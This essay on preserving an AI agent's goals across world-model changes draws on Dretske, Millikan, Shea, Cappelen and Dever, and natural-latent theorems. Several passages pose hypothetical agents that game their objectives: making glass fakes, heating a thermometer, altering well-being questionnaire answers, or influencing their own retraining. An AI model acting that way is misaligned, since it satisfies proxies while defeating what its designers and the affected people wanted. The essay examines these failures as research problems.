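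A series of reasonable choices can also take a concept far from where it started. Kitcher describes how scientists may gradually add new ways of fixing what a term refers to and drop old ones, until none of the original ways remain, even though each stage overlapped with the one before. An agent that compared each new concept only with the one before it could change its goal completely and still pass every test. To detect this, it would have to keep the original connections and test every later concept against them.

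## A bacterium in the wrong hemisphere: Dretske on information, function and error

When people copy a message repeatedly, it can change as a concept does, a little at a time, until nothing of the original remains. Fred Dretske concluded from this that a signal carries information about something only if it makes that thing certain. His book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) was mainly about knowledge. Roughly, he held that a person knows something if she believes it and her belief carries the information that it is so. Miranda's belief that a climber was in trouble would fail this test if she had seen only moonlight on a waterfall.

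Dretske started from communication theory, which the engineer Claude Shannon developed to measure how much information a channel can transmit. An event of probability $p$ generates $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a correct forecast of rain in the Sahara is worth more bits than a correct forecast of sunshine. But the number of bits doesn't determine what the information is about. Heads on one coin and tails on another each generate one bit. Dretske therefore needed a definition of content as well as amount. As Barwise and Seligman state it, $r$'s being $F$ carries the information that $s$ is $G$, to a person with prior knowledge $k$, if and only if

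$$P(s \text{ is } G \mid r \text{ is } F,\, k) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(s \text{ is } G \mid k) < 1$$

For example, $r$ might be the bulb of a flashlight and $s$ its switch. If the bulb can light only when the switch is on, a lit bulb carries the information that the switch is on to anyone who didn't already know it.

This definition looks promising for a goal that has to survive a change of world model. If a record in an agent's memory makes it certain that a stone is carbon, it also makes it certain that the stone's nuclei have six protons, whether or not the agent has heard of protons. A goal tied to what the record carries information about would therefore survive the discovery of nuclei. The problem is that the record also carries much other information, such as the fact that a certain pattern of light has reached the webcam.

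The prior knowledge $k$ causes a further difficulty. Suppose Judith's flashlight has a slider and a push button. A flash doesn't carry the information that she pushed the button, because the slider would have had the same effect. But it does carry that information to someone who knows the slider is broken. So the information in a signal can change as an agent learns, and the agent has to express $k$ in some ontology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that Dretske later removed $k$ because knowledge is already about something, so it cannot explain how anything comes to be about something. In the revised version, an event indicates a state of affairs if that state of affairs obtains and, while certain "channel conditions" hold, has probability 1 given the event.

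### A hundred copies

Dretske also held that if $A$ carries the information that $B$, and $B$ carries the information that $C$, then $A$ carries the information that $C$. He called this the Xerox principle. Fields and Glazebrook illustrate it in channel theory with a person reading a map of a mountain. One channel connects her perceptions with the map, and another connects the map with the mountain. To join the channels, we pair each act of reading a map with the act of making that map. Through these pairs, her perceptions can carry information about a mountain she has never seen.

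Now suppose we relaxed the definition and accepted a probability of 99%. Let a message be either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and let each copy have a 1% chance of reversing the one before. If copy $n$ is right with probability $p_n$, the next copy is right if neither has gone wrong or if a new error undoes an old one:

$$p_{n+1} = 0.99\,p_n + 0.01\,(1-p_n), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_n = \frac{1 + 0.98^n}{2}$$

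The tenth copy is right about 91% of the time and the hundredth about 57%, hardly better than a coin toss. Yet each copy met the relaxed standard for carrying information about the one before, so by the Xerox principle the hundredth should carry the information in the original. Dretske kept the principle and rejected every standard below 1. (Barwise and Seligman report him as arguing that enough copying brings the probability close to zero. That can happen if the message has a great many possible values, but with two it approaches one half.)

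We can read the copies as successive revisions of a world model. Suppose an agent must decide at each revision which of two new quantities continues its old goal, and is right 99 times in 100. After a hundred revisions, it has a 57% chance of pursuing the quantity that continues its original goal. A chain of exact infomorphisms would avoid this loss.

A copyist can limit the accumulated error by making three copies at each stage and going by the majority. A stage then fails only about 3 times in 10,000, and after a hundred stages the message is still right 97% of the time. An agent could also keep its original goal and translate it afresh into each new model. Its error would then stay at 1%, provided that translating across many revisions at once is no harder than translating across one.

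Majority voting works only if the errors are largely independent, and errors in translating a concept may be systematic. Suppose 99% of birds fly. Every penguin is a bird, but no penguin flies, so two steps with probabilities of 1 and 0.99 can lead to a conclusion with probability 0. An agent that looks for the easiest way to satisfy its goal may seek out such exceptions. Glass fakes may be rare among the stones that programmers examine but common among those that a diamond-making agent produces, if glass is easier to make.

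### Certainty under normal conditions

Eyes and instruments sometimes err, so the probability that a scene is as it looks is seldom 1. If we apply Dretske's definition strictly, perception carries almost no information and hardly anybody knows anything. Dretske replied that we take certain conditions for granted whenever we assign a probability. We give a tossed coin a probability of one half of landing heads because we ignore the possibility that somebody will snatch it out of the air. We ignore unusual circumstances in the same way when we make everyday judgements about perception. At a murder trial, where more is at stake, we might consider more of the things that could have misled a witness.

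Barwise and Seligman point out a drawback of this reply. It makes whether a signal carries information depend on which probabilities we choose, and so on how strict a standard we adopt. They think Dretske plays this down in his book, though his answer to the sceptic makes it unavoidable. Their own theory leaves open a similar choice, about which tokens count as normal. That choice poses the same danger for a goal, because an agent that sets aside the possibility that somebody has put a picture in front of its webcam has no reason to check.

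Barwise and Seligman also object that, by Dretske's definition, no signal can carry the information that there are infinitely many prime numbers, because the probability of that is 1 whatever anyone knows. Many philosophers think that "water is H₂O" is also a necessary truth. If they are right, some discoveries that change people's ontologies don't count as information under the definition.

### Channels with probabilities

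An alternative is to keep the regularities of channel theory but let them hold to a degree. Fields and Glazebrook describe how Gerard Allwein and his colleagues combined the theory with Shannon's. The tokens are possible outcomes, the types are events, and a constraint such as $\text{ON} \vdash \text{LIT}$ comes with the probability that a flashlight is lit given that it is on. (The general formula in Fields and Glazebrook's paper reverses the two types, but their explanation is clear.) For a flashlight that fails once in a thousand presses, the constraint holds with probability 0.999, so an agent can prefer that flashlight to one that fails once in ten.

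Seligman (2009), in *Channels*, also extends the theory from logic to probability. Naderian (2022), in *Situation Theory and Channel theory as a Unified Framework*, proposes a network of different models of information, some logical and some numerical, connected by channels that translate between them. An agent with several world models might use such a network, though someone would still have to supply the translations.

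Isaac (2018) offers a probabilistic account of content that needs no threshold. He represents a signal's content as a list of numbers, each the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. For the copied message, each number compares the probability of an original value given the copy with its probability without the copy. If the first copy reads 1, the number is about +0.99 bits for an original 1 and −5.64 bits for an original 0. If the hundredth copy reads 1, the numbers are only +0.18 and −0.21. The information declines gradually as the message is recopied.

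Degrees of reliability would help an agent choose between flashlights, but they don't settle what its goal is about. A webcam image of a diamond raises the probability of a diamond, but also of a good fake and of a picture taped to the lens. The sizes of these increases don't determine which of the three the agent ought to want, or when it has made a mistake.

### A magnet that points the wrong way

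Certain ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets called magnetosomes. Oxygen is poisonous to these bacteria. In the northern hemisphere, the earth's magnetic field slopes downwards towards the north, so a bacterium that follows its magnet north also swims down into sediment that contains little oxygen. In the southern hemisphere, the field slopes upwards towards the north. If somebody moves a northern bacterium there, it follows its magnet up into oxygen-rich water and dies. A bar magnet can also lure the bacterium upwards while it is still in the northern hemisphere.

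This seems to be a mistake. Dretske discussed the bacteria in 1986 while looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", but his earlier theory can't count this as one, because on that theory nothing can indicate what is not so. Suppose the channel conditions include being in the northern hemisphere. The magnet then carries information about oxygen in the north, but in the south the conditions fail and it carries none, rather than carrying false information. If the conditions instead allow either hemisphere, the probability of finding oxygen-poor water in the magnet's direction is below 1 everywhere, so the magnet doesn't carry the information even in the north.

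Theories based on causes have the same problem. Suppose that a mental state represents whatever causes it. Cats usually cause a certain state in Joan, but one evening a small fox causes it. Intuitively, she has mistaken a fox for a cat. But since foxes can also cause the state, the theory implies that it represents "a cat or a small fox", and Joan is right. The cause of every apparent error becomes part of what the state represents. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

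One response is to let only certain situations determine what a state means. In his 1981 book, Dretske chose the period in which a person learns a concept. If a teacher shows Joan only cats during that period, her state comes to mean "cat", and a later fox can cause it by mistake. Fodor objected that a fox would have caused the same state if one had appeared during the lessons, so even then the state was linked to foxes as well as cats. The objection applies equally to a neural network, because the absence of foxes from its training data doesn't show that it learned to exclude them.

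In 1986, Dretske added that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Something can have a function and fail to perform it. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can't secrete any. Theories of this kind are called teleosemantic, and most of their defenders explain a thing's function by its history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood, rather than of making a thumping noise, because pumping blood helped the ancestors of today's animals to survive and reproduce.

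The bacterium's magnet now has something to get wrong, but there are several descriptions of its function, and they disagree about when it errs:

| What the magnet has the function of indicating | Bacterium moved south | Bar magnet nearby |
|---|---|---|
| The direction of oxygen-poor water | Error | Error |
| The direction of geomagnetic north | Correct | Error |
| The direction of the local magnetic field | Correct | Correct |

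Natural selection doesn't obviously single out any of the three. The bacterium's ancestors used the local magnetic field to follow geomagnetic north, which led them to oxygen-poor water, so whatever selected for one also selected for the others.

Dretske answered that only creatures that can learn have representations with definite content. Giving the bacterium a light sensor as well as a magnet would not make the content of its inner state definite, because the state might then have the function of indicating "magnetic north or dim light". But if a creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, there is no fixed list of signs for its state to be about. This account would fit an agent that learned to recognize diamonds by sight, then by hardness and then by how they burn. However, philosophers dispute whether learning solves the problem, since the agent must already have some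 standard for accepting one new test for diamonds and rejecting another. Requiring learning also seems to imply that innate perceptual systems cannot make mistakes. Dretske apparently dropped this general requirement in 1988, though he still thought that the kind of content that explains behaviour has to come from learning.

### Millikan, Neander and Shea on the magnet

On Ruth Millikan's account, the content of a representation depends on how organisms use it. A representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and its content is the condition that explains how consumers of that kind succeeded in the past. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger and wasted energy when there wasn't, so the splash means danger. The splash only has to have coincided with danger often enough for the habit of diving to help beavers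 overall, so it need not be reliable in Dretske's sense.

For the bacterium, the consumer is whatever propels it. Swimming in the magnet's direction kept its ancestors alive because it led them to oxygen-poor water, so the magnet represents oxygen-poor water and misrepresents in the southern hemisphere. Similarly, when a frog snaps at a small dark moving thing, the signal from its eyes means that there is food, because neither moving dots nor images on the retina ever nourished a frog.

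Critics have asked why the content stops there. The frog's ancestors also needed oxygen and gravity to benefit from a fly. Some of Millikan's interpreters reply that these conditions hold whether or not the frog sees a fly, so they aren't specific to the signal. Karen Neander argued that on Millikan's theory the signal would have to mean "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby", since the frog's ancestors needed those conditions too. Millikan answered that a frog's eyes receive nothing that carries information about infections or crows, so they can't have the function of producing signals that match such a detailed condition.

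Neander gives more weight to what a sensory system responds to. The function of the frog's visual system is to produce a signal in response to small, dark, moving things, so the signal represents those things. A frog that snaps at a pellet of the right size and speed has seen it correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. By this test, the bacterium's magnet represents magnetism rather than oxygen, which has no effect on it. The magnet therefore still works properly in the southern hemisphere, although the bacterium is in the wrong place.

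Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts from the tasks a system has the function of performing. Those functions can come from natural selection, learning from feedback or contributing to an organism's survival. An inner state correlates with many things, and Shea picks out the correlations that directly explain the system's success. The magnet's correlation with north explains the bacterium's survival only because the oxygen-poor water is to the north, while its correlation with oxygen-poor water explains survival directly. By this standard, the bacterium errs in the southern hemisphere. But Shea also requires a system to achieve its outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and a bacterium with a single magnet may be too simple to meet this requirement.

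Neander's answer concentrates on what sets off a detector, which helps a designer predict what an agent will do in a new place. Millikan's and Shea's answers concentrate on what made the detector worth having, which is closer to what the designer wanted from it. When a northern bacterium is moved to the southern hemisphere, it still follows its magnet, but the magnet no longer leads it to the oxygen-free water that made the detector worth having.

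### Goals with a history

Function is useful for defining goals because it can stay the same while the agent's model changes. Hearts had the function of pumping blood long before anybody knew it, and a beaver's splash would still mean danger if beavers learned to classify their predators differently. Suppose the diamond maximizer's type-6 records have the function of guiding it to carbon. After it learns nuclear physics, it replaces them with records of six-proton nuclei. The new records have no history of their own, but Millikan allows a new item to derive its function from the mechanism that produced it. If the agent's learning procedure has the function of keeping its records of carbon up to date, the new records also have the function of guiding it to carbon. The same reasoning applies to an agent that re-encodes carbon to save computation. Unlike de Blanc's method, this approach doesn't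 require anybody to compare the states of the old and new models.

But the procedure's history may fit several targets. Perhaps every stone that earned a reward during training was a diamond, looked like one on the webcam, and satisfied the person who labelled the pictures. Millikan's treatment of the frog doesn't carry over easily to this case. A pellet that looks like a fly doesn't feed a frog, so natural selection distinguishes food from things that look like food. In ordinary training with labelled pictures, the changes to a network depend on the labels. A glass fake that fools the labeller strengthens the same connections as a real diamond, so the labeller's approval explains why the network's "diamond" state survives.

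The designers could reply that an artefact's function comes from what its designer intended, and that they intended diamonds. The state then malfunctions whenever it responds to glass. This is a reasonable way to say what the agent ought to pursue, but it makes the state's content depend on what the designers had in mind. If they never decided whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, or which kind of mass they wanted, the state's content is undetermined on those points too.

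We also have to decide how much of the history counts. The ancestors of penguins and emus used their forelimbs to fly, but nobody thinks a penguin's flippers are now for flying. Some philosophers therefore hold that only recent selection determines a function. Under that rule, if a company retrains a diamond-seeking agent to please jewellers, the agent's old state may gradually acquire the function of finding whatever jewellers will buy. A designer who wants to preserve the original goal would need the opposite rule, under which earlier history takes precedence.

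Paul Pietroski gives an example in which a state's function is far from what a creature seems to want. Colour-blind animals called kimu acquire a mutation that puts them in a certain brain state when they see red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. The mutation spreads only because the climb takes them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Pietroski thinks the kimu see red and want to see more of it, but he argues that Millikan's theory implies the state represents the absence of predators.

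If the predators move to the hilltops, the kimu will presumably go on climbing, even though their brain state is in error on Millikan's theory. An agent could likewise have a state whose function was to lead it to diamonds and still fill the universe with glass. So teleosemantics can supply a standard for judging whether an agent has gone wrong, but the agent won't necessarily correct itself by that standard. It would need some motive to find out what its states were for and to act on the answer.

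Relying on history has another odd consequence. In a well-known philosophical thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally creates Swampman, an exact duplicate of a living person. Most teleosemantic theories imply that Swampman's thoughts are about nothing because he has no history, even though he behaves just like the original. On these theories, two neural networks with identical connections could similarly have different goals because their training differed. An engineer with no record of a network's training could not work out from the network alone what its states were supposed to represent.

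### Horses, or cows at night

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue between Steve, a philosopher, and John, an alignment researcher, applies the disjunction problem to interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. Researchers often look for a pattern of activity that occurs when, and only when, an image contains a horse. Suppose they find one that fits this description, except that it also occurs when the network mistakes a cow at night for a horse. A researcher who relies on correlations may conclude that the pattern means "horse or cow at night", or that it stands for several unrelated things. John suggests, following Millikan, that the researcher should ask what training optimized the pattern to do. He isn't sure this is the right theory, but he thinks it at least allows for mistakes.

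Other writers on alignment have stated the idea more generally, saying that a symbol means whatever some process has optimized it to reflect accurately. This explains why a map is about a city and the city isn't about the map. Correlation can't explain that, because it is symmetric, but somebody adjusted the map to fit the city. An agent, however, changes the world to fit its goal, so the goal can't get its content from how accurately it reflects the world. It would have to be about whatever it has the function of bringing about. Shea, for one, sets desires aside as a harder case.

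A commenter on the dialogue doubts that past selection can distinguish horses from cows at night. If none of a person's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, nothing selected against a horse detector that responded to one. The commenter suggests looking at future selection instead, so that the detector was malfunctioning if its response to the cow leads to its correction. That would settle some cases, but it would make an agent's present goal depend on future events. An agent with influence over its own retraining could then affect what its goal had meant before the retraining.

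Another commenter would ignore the network's history and look at its predictions. If the "horse" pattern leads the network to predict that a flashlight would reveal a horse, the network was wrong about the cow. If it predicts brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability, the pattern may mean "horse or cow at night". Researchers could test this without a record of the training. The test also works for distinctions that never affected anyone's survival, such as the one between stars and comets. But it is less useful for an agent that can choose its own observations. An agent whose only goal is to see pictures of diamonds may correctly predict that a stone is glass and still put it in front of the webcam.

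The dialogue's readers also question whether the parts of a network have functions at all, since training selects for the performance of the whole network. A network might recognize horses perfectly by combining many detectors, one of which responds to horses, cows at night, submarines and the back legs of tarantulas. One part may also correct another's errors, so a detector that looks faulty in isolation may do no harm. Steve has a related worry that a language model that writes that the earth is flat may be performing its function well if its training selected for predicting the next word of a text, even though we may want to say that it has misrepresented the earth.

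Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, question the assumption that an AI system's concepts must match ours. They imagine a program that searches medical records, weather data and much else to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It identifies a single factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. This factor might be a real cause for which people have no concept, even though to us it looks like an arbitrary list, like "horse or cow at night". If so, we would miss the discovery by treating it as an error.

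The states of such a system may also get their content in a different way from ours. Cappelen and Dever suggest that for GPT-3, an early large language model, how a web archive extracted the training text might play a part, though they don't think that just anything could. If someone claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing because of where its quartz crystals lie, we can reply that the crystals do nothing that would explain why the rock's "statement" is true in some conditions and false in others. When an AI's contents are too strange for that test, Cappelen and Dever recommend asking what role contents play in explaining and assessing a system, then looking for facts about the AI that could play a similar role.

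People could borrow a concept from such a system by coining a word for it. For example, "gloobish" could mean "has the feature that the AI picks out when its red light flashes". Cappelen and Dever warn that this gives us only a label, just as someone who knows no Greek could coin a word for whatever a line of Greek means and still not understand the line. A designer could put "gloobish" into a goal without knowing what the goal required.

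Cappelen and Dever apply their argument to Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. If an AI has no concept of injury or harm, nobody can give it this instruction directly. They suggest looking for one of the AI's own concepts whose content depends on facts about human flourishing. This is a sensible start, but it isn't enough to pick out the right concept. A concept of people's answers to well-being questionnaires also depends on how well they are, and an AI that used it could obey its version of the First Law by changing the answers.

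## Two observers of one gas: natural latents

Two models can predict exactly the same observations and have quite different contents. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this point about scientific theories. It is a problem for carrying a goal from one model to another, because matching predictions don't imply matching concepts. Yet people with different brains and upbringings usually mean the same thing by "hot". The alignment researcher John Wentworth explains this with his natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that most human concepts summarize the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away from it, and that a wide range of minds converge on approximately the same summaries. If he is right, a goal written in such concepts should have a counterpart in most models that an agent could adopt later.

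*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem that gives the hypothesis some mathematical support. Alice and Bob predict the same observations, but their models contain different latents (variables that neither of them observes). Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose Alice and Bob are modelling a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let $X_1$ be the detailed state of a chunk of gas at one end, including the position and velocity of every molecule, and let $X_2$ be the same for a chunk at the other end. Alice's latent $\Lambda^A$ is the temperature. Bob's latent $\Lambda^B$ might be a quantum description of the whole container, or something nobody has thought of.

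Their models must give $X_1$ and $X_2$ the same joint probabilities, though they may disagree about everything else. Each latent must also mediate between the chunks, which means that it accounts for all the dependence between them:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Temperature accounts, at least approximately, for what we can learn about one chunk of a gas from a distant chunk. If we don't know the temperature, we can learn a lot, because if one chunk is hot, the other probably is too. Once we know the temperature, the molecules in one chunk give us almost no further information about those in the other, because countless collisions have scrambled the details.

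A latent is redundant if we can compute it from either observable alone, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. Temperature nearly meets this condition too, because each chunk has enough molecules for us to estimate it precisely. Wentworth and Lorell's other example is the colour of a bicycle, which we can tell from any small patch of a photograph of it.

A latent is natural if it is both mediating and redundant. Many latents are only one or the other. The complete state of the container mediates between the chunks, but nobody could work it out from one chunk alone. Whether the gas is above freezing is easy to tell from either chunk, but it doesn't mediate, because even after we know this, one chunk would still help us predict whether the other was at 20 degrees or 80.

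### Why Bob's model must contain the temperature

The central theorem is that any mediating latent determines any redundant one. To prove this in the exact case, let $\Lambda$ be the mediating latent and $\Lambda'$ the redundant one, and suppose we know the value of $\Lambda$. Then $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But both equal $\Lambda'$, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary. (If a fair coin flip were independent of itself, the probability of getting heads and heads on that one flip would be ½ × ½ = ¼, but it is ½.) So each value of $\Lambda$ allows only one value of $\Lambda'$.

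Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so it determines Alice's temperature. The argument also uses the fact that Alice and Bob give the observables $X_1$ and $X_2$ the same probabilities. Since $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are always equal in Alice's model, they are always equal in Bob's too, even if he has never thought of computing either. If Bob's latent is also natural, the theorem applies in both directions, so the two latents are the same apart from their labels.

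Alice can't get this guarantee with any less. Bob is free to use $X_1$ itself as his latent, because once we know $X_1$, nothing about the other chunk can tell us more about it. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob could equally have used $X_2$, so her latent must be a function of that as well, which makes it redundant. Natural latents are therefore the only mediating latents that are sure to translate. (A constant would also translate, but it doesn't mediate between dependent observables and would be useless as a goal.)

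Real latents are rarely exact, so Wentworth and Lorell extend the theorem to approximations. They measure errors in bits, using the entropy $H(\Lambda' \mid X)$, the average uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains when we know $X$. If this is at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ for each observable, and the observables still share at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits of information given $\Lambda$, then

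$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

Their numerical example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias. The median is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same median as the first. The two medians are likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a prior probability of about 0.06. The exact calculation gives a redundancy error of 0.058 bits, so the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

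That bound is loose. Carol can determine the first batch's median exactly from the first batch, so the bound needs to include only the 0.058 bits for the second batch. The actual uncertainty about the median, given the bias, is about 0.04 bits.

### Rewriting a goal

If Alice's latent is natural, there is a function $g$ such that $\Lambda^A = g(\Lambda^B)$. Any utility function $U$ over her latent then has an equivalent over Bob's:

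$$U'(\Lambda^B) = U(g(\Lambda^B))$$

Alice and Bob can be the same agent before and after it changes its model. The formula resembles the exact translation along an infomorphism, but that translation required someone to supply the maps. With natural latents, the agent can know that a translation will exist before it sees the new model.

This would help de Blanc's agent, whose temperature goal lost its meaning when it adopted a quantum model. By the theorem, whatever variable the quantum model uses to explain why distant parts of the gas resemble each other must also determine the temperature. It would also help Yudkowsky's AIXI-atomic, which considers the hypothesis that a classical computer is simulating quantum physics. Under that hypothesis, the state of the simulation explains the agent's observations, so a goal about a natural latent over those observations would apply to the simulated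 gas and not to the classical atoms outside the simulation.

Redundancy can also rule out some ways of cheating. An agent whose goal was the thermometer reading could satisfy it by holding a match to the thermometer. If its model allows for matches, nobody can compute the reading from a distant chunk of gas, so the reading is not a redundant latent over the thermometer and that chunk. But if $X_1$ and $X_2$ were two successive readings of the same thermometer, the warmth of its bulb might be the natural latent, and the match would satisfy the goal. A designer should therefore choose observables that no single trick can affect all at once.

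One option for the diamond maximizer is to compare a stone with itself at a later time. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents wherever a system loses most of the information about its earlier state but conserves some of it. A stone's vibrations today are almost useless for predicting its vibrations next year, but its crystal structure will probably be the same.

A goal about a natural latent is bound to pass the carry-over test, which the goal of protecting rivers failed when an agent switched to French concepts. The theorem doesn't apply to the French agent because its concepts don't mediate. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the widths of a watercourse at two bridges. Even among *rivières*, a large width at one bridge makes a large width at the next more likely, so the concept "*rivière*" doesn't fully explain the correlation. To explain it, the agent would need some variable for size, and it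 could then recover "river". The theorem doesn't guarantee that the goal will carry over if the agent stops trying to predict widths.

A small error in bits does not guarantee a small loss of utility either. If a translation is wrong once in a thousand cases, the remaining uncertainty can be as little as 0.01 bits. But if each mistake reduces utility by a million units, the expected loss is a thousand units per case.

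### Certainty from each observable

Exact redundancy is Dretske's certainty condition applied to each observable. For every possible value $x$ of $X_1$,

$$P(\Lambda = f_1(x) \mid X_1 = x) = 1$$

and the same holds for $X_2$. Dretske also required that the fact was not certain beforehand, which excludes a latent that never varies. Each chunk of gas therefore carries the information, in his sense, that the temperature is what it is.

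Under Dretske's definition, a record of a stone also carries information about the image on the webcam. Requiring certainty from more than one observable helps with this weakness. Suppose $X_1$ is a picture of the stone and $X_2$ is the scratch it leaves on glass. We can't recover the pattern of light on the webcam from the scratch, so that pattern isn't redundant. The stone's material might be redundant, because we might be able to recover it from either the picture or the scratch.

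The error terms relax the demand for certainty, which Dretske refused to do because errors build up when people copy copies. They build up here too. If each copy has a 1% chance of error, it leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the one before, so after 13 copies the summed bound exceeds the single bit in the message and no longer constrains anything. If Alice instead translates her original latent directly into the hundredth model, the bound is as tight as it was for the first, provided that the hundredth model still makes the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ and its latent mediates between them equally well.

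The conditions for an exact natural latent have to be relaxed somewhat. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) relates natural latents to two older measures from information theory. Gács and Körner measured the most information that two observers can each compute from their own observations and be certain of agreeing on. Wyner measured the least information that a complete explanation of the dependence between their observations must contain. An exact natural latent exists only if the two amounts are equal, and a little noise is enough to make them differ. Suppose one observer sees a fair bit and the other sees a copy of it, which is replaced by a fresh coin toss 1% of the time. The observers still share 0.955 bits of information on average, but they can't be certain of agreeing on anything, because every combination of values is possible.

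*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calculates how close to natural a latent can get. Imagine that Alice and Bob watch a room through cameras in opposite corners. Let $R_1$ be the information about the latent that Bob's feed would add to Alice's, let $R_2$ be what hers would add to his, and let $M$ be the dependence between the feeds that the latent leaves unexplained. Then, with $I$ for mutual information,

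$$R_1 + R_2 = I(\Lambda; X_1, X_2) - I(X_1; X_2) + M$$

A latent that explains everything has $M = 0$, but it usually has to contain more information than the feeds share, and the excess shows up in $R_1$ and $R_2$. If the feeds are single numbers with a joint normal distribution and correlation $\rho$, the best such latent has $R_1 = R_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\rho)$ bits. This value rises towards half a bit as the feeds become more alike, then drops to zero when they are identical.

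The same half bit appears with a coin or die of unknown bias. A second run of equal length doubles the data and halves the variance of the estimate, which provides another half bit of information however long the runs are. The errors can be smaller if the latent may leave some of the dependence unexplained. For nearly identical feeds, the best compromise reduces each error to about a fifth of a bit.

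These calculations allow a latent to contain randomness of its own, whereas the translation theorem needs latents that the observables determine, at least approximately. Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, connects the two by proving that whenever a random natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one whose total error is at most 1,771 times as large. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Commenters on his post have since reduced the factor to 96, and one found that it can't go below about 1.95. Even with a factor of 96, a total error of 0.01 bits might grow to almost one bit, the amount of information in a fair coin toss.

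### When the predictions differ

The most worrying assumption is that the two observers make the same predictions about the observables, because many changes of ontology begin with a failed prediction. Wentworth and Lorell require this agreement only for the chosen observables. They suggest that scientists who want their concepts to survive future theories should use natural latents over parts of the world that current theories already predict correctly.

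Newtonian mass fits this advice fairly well. Let $X_1$ be how a slow body tips a balance and $X_2$ how it responds to a push. Both depend on the body's mass, and any variable a relativistic physicist uses to explain the connection between them must also determine that mass. But the theorem fixes $g$ only for cases with nonzero probability in the shared predictions, so it doesn't determine whether Newtonian mass corresponds to rest mass or relativistic mass for an agent that works with fast bodies. Likewise, "diamond" and "looks like a diamond to the programmers" count as the same latent as long as nothing in the shared predictions separates them.

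An agent's actions can also break the conditions the guarantee depends on. If the agent heats one end of the container, the chunks no longer have the same temperature, and the latent its goal was about is no longer redundant. Its designers would have to specify what they wanted for a gas out of equilibrium.

Newton's predictions for slow bodies are also slightly wrong, and near agreement between two models doesn't always make their natural latents match. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample with a channel that transmits a million bits. Alice is almost sure that the output equals the input, in which case the whole message is a natural latent. Bob is almost sure that the channel is broken and the output is unrelated noise, so his natural latent is empty. Each gives the other's view a probability of about $2^{-50}$. About 50 bits of evidence, as much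 as a run of 50 heads from a fair coin, would persuade one of them of the other's view, yet their latents differ by a million bits.

A commenter on the post doubts that this is a defect, because a short paper reporting one decisive experiment can completely change how neuroscientists divide up the brain, and their concepts should change when that happens. I find this persuasive about concepts, but it doesn't help a designer whose goal was defined in terms of the old ones.

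One possible precaution is to choose a latent with several models in mind. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) proves that if a latent is robustly natural over a mixture of distributions, it is natural over each of them. An agent unsure which of several models was right could look for such a latent before committing its goal to one latent, though the right model would still have to be among those it had thought of.

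### Where there is no natural latent, or the wrong one

Some observables have no natural latent. Suppose we toss two fair coins, and a lamp lights if they match. Any two of these three observables are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. A latent computable from each observable alone would have to be constant, and a constant doesn't explain why the lamp depends on the two coins together.

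Where a natural latent does exist, the theorem shows that Bob's model determines it, but not where in the model to find it. In principle, Alice could set Bob's latent to some value, have his model generate a chunk of gas, and take its temperature with her own $f_1$. She would need to know which part of his model was the latent and how to set it. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) describes natural latents as a bridge between the inside of a neural network's model and the inside of a human's, but someone would still have to find the latent in the network's model.

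*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, 2025) shows that hidden concepts can be identifiable from data, without assumptions about their type, if the observations come from sufficiently diverse classes. Tests on synthetic and real data support the result. This suggests teaching an agent a goal about diamonds by showing it many different kinds of things that do and don't contain carbon, instead of more pictures of the same diamonds.

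People may also care about things that are not natural latents. A man who hides his unhappiness may show no sign of it in his face or words. His unhappiness is then not redundant over those observables, although it matters a great deal to him and his friends. An agent restricted to natural latents over faces and words could represent only something like his apparent mood. Adding a brain scan to the observables would not help by itself, because a redundant latent would still have to be recoverable from the face and the words.

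### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with whole systems of concepts. Its claim, as Kirchner summarizes it in *Elementary condensation* (2026), is roughly that data has a right set of concepts and that any two agents who carve up the data well enough will agree on them.

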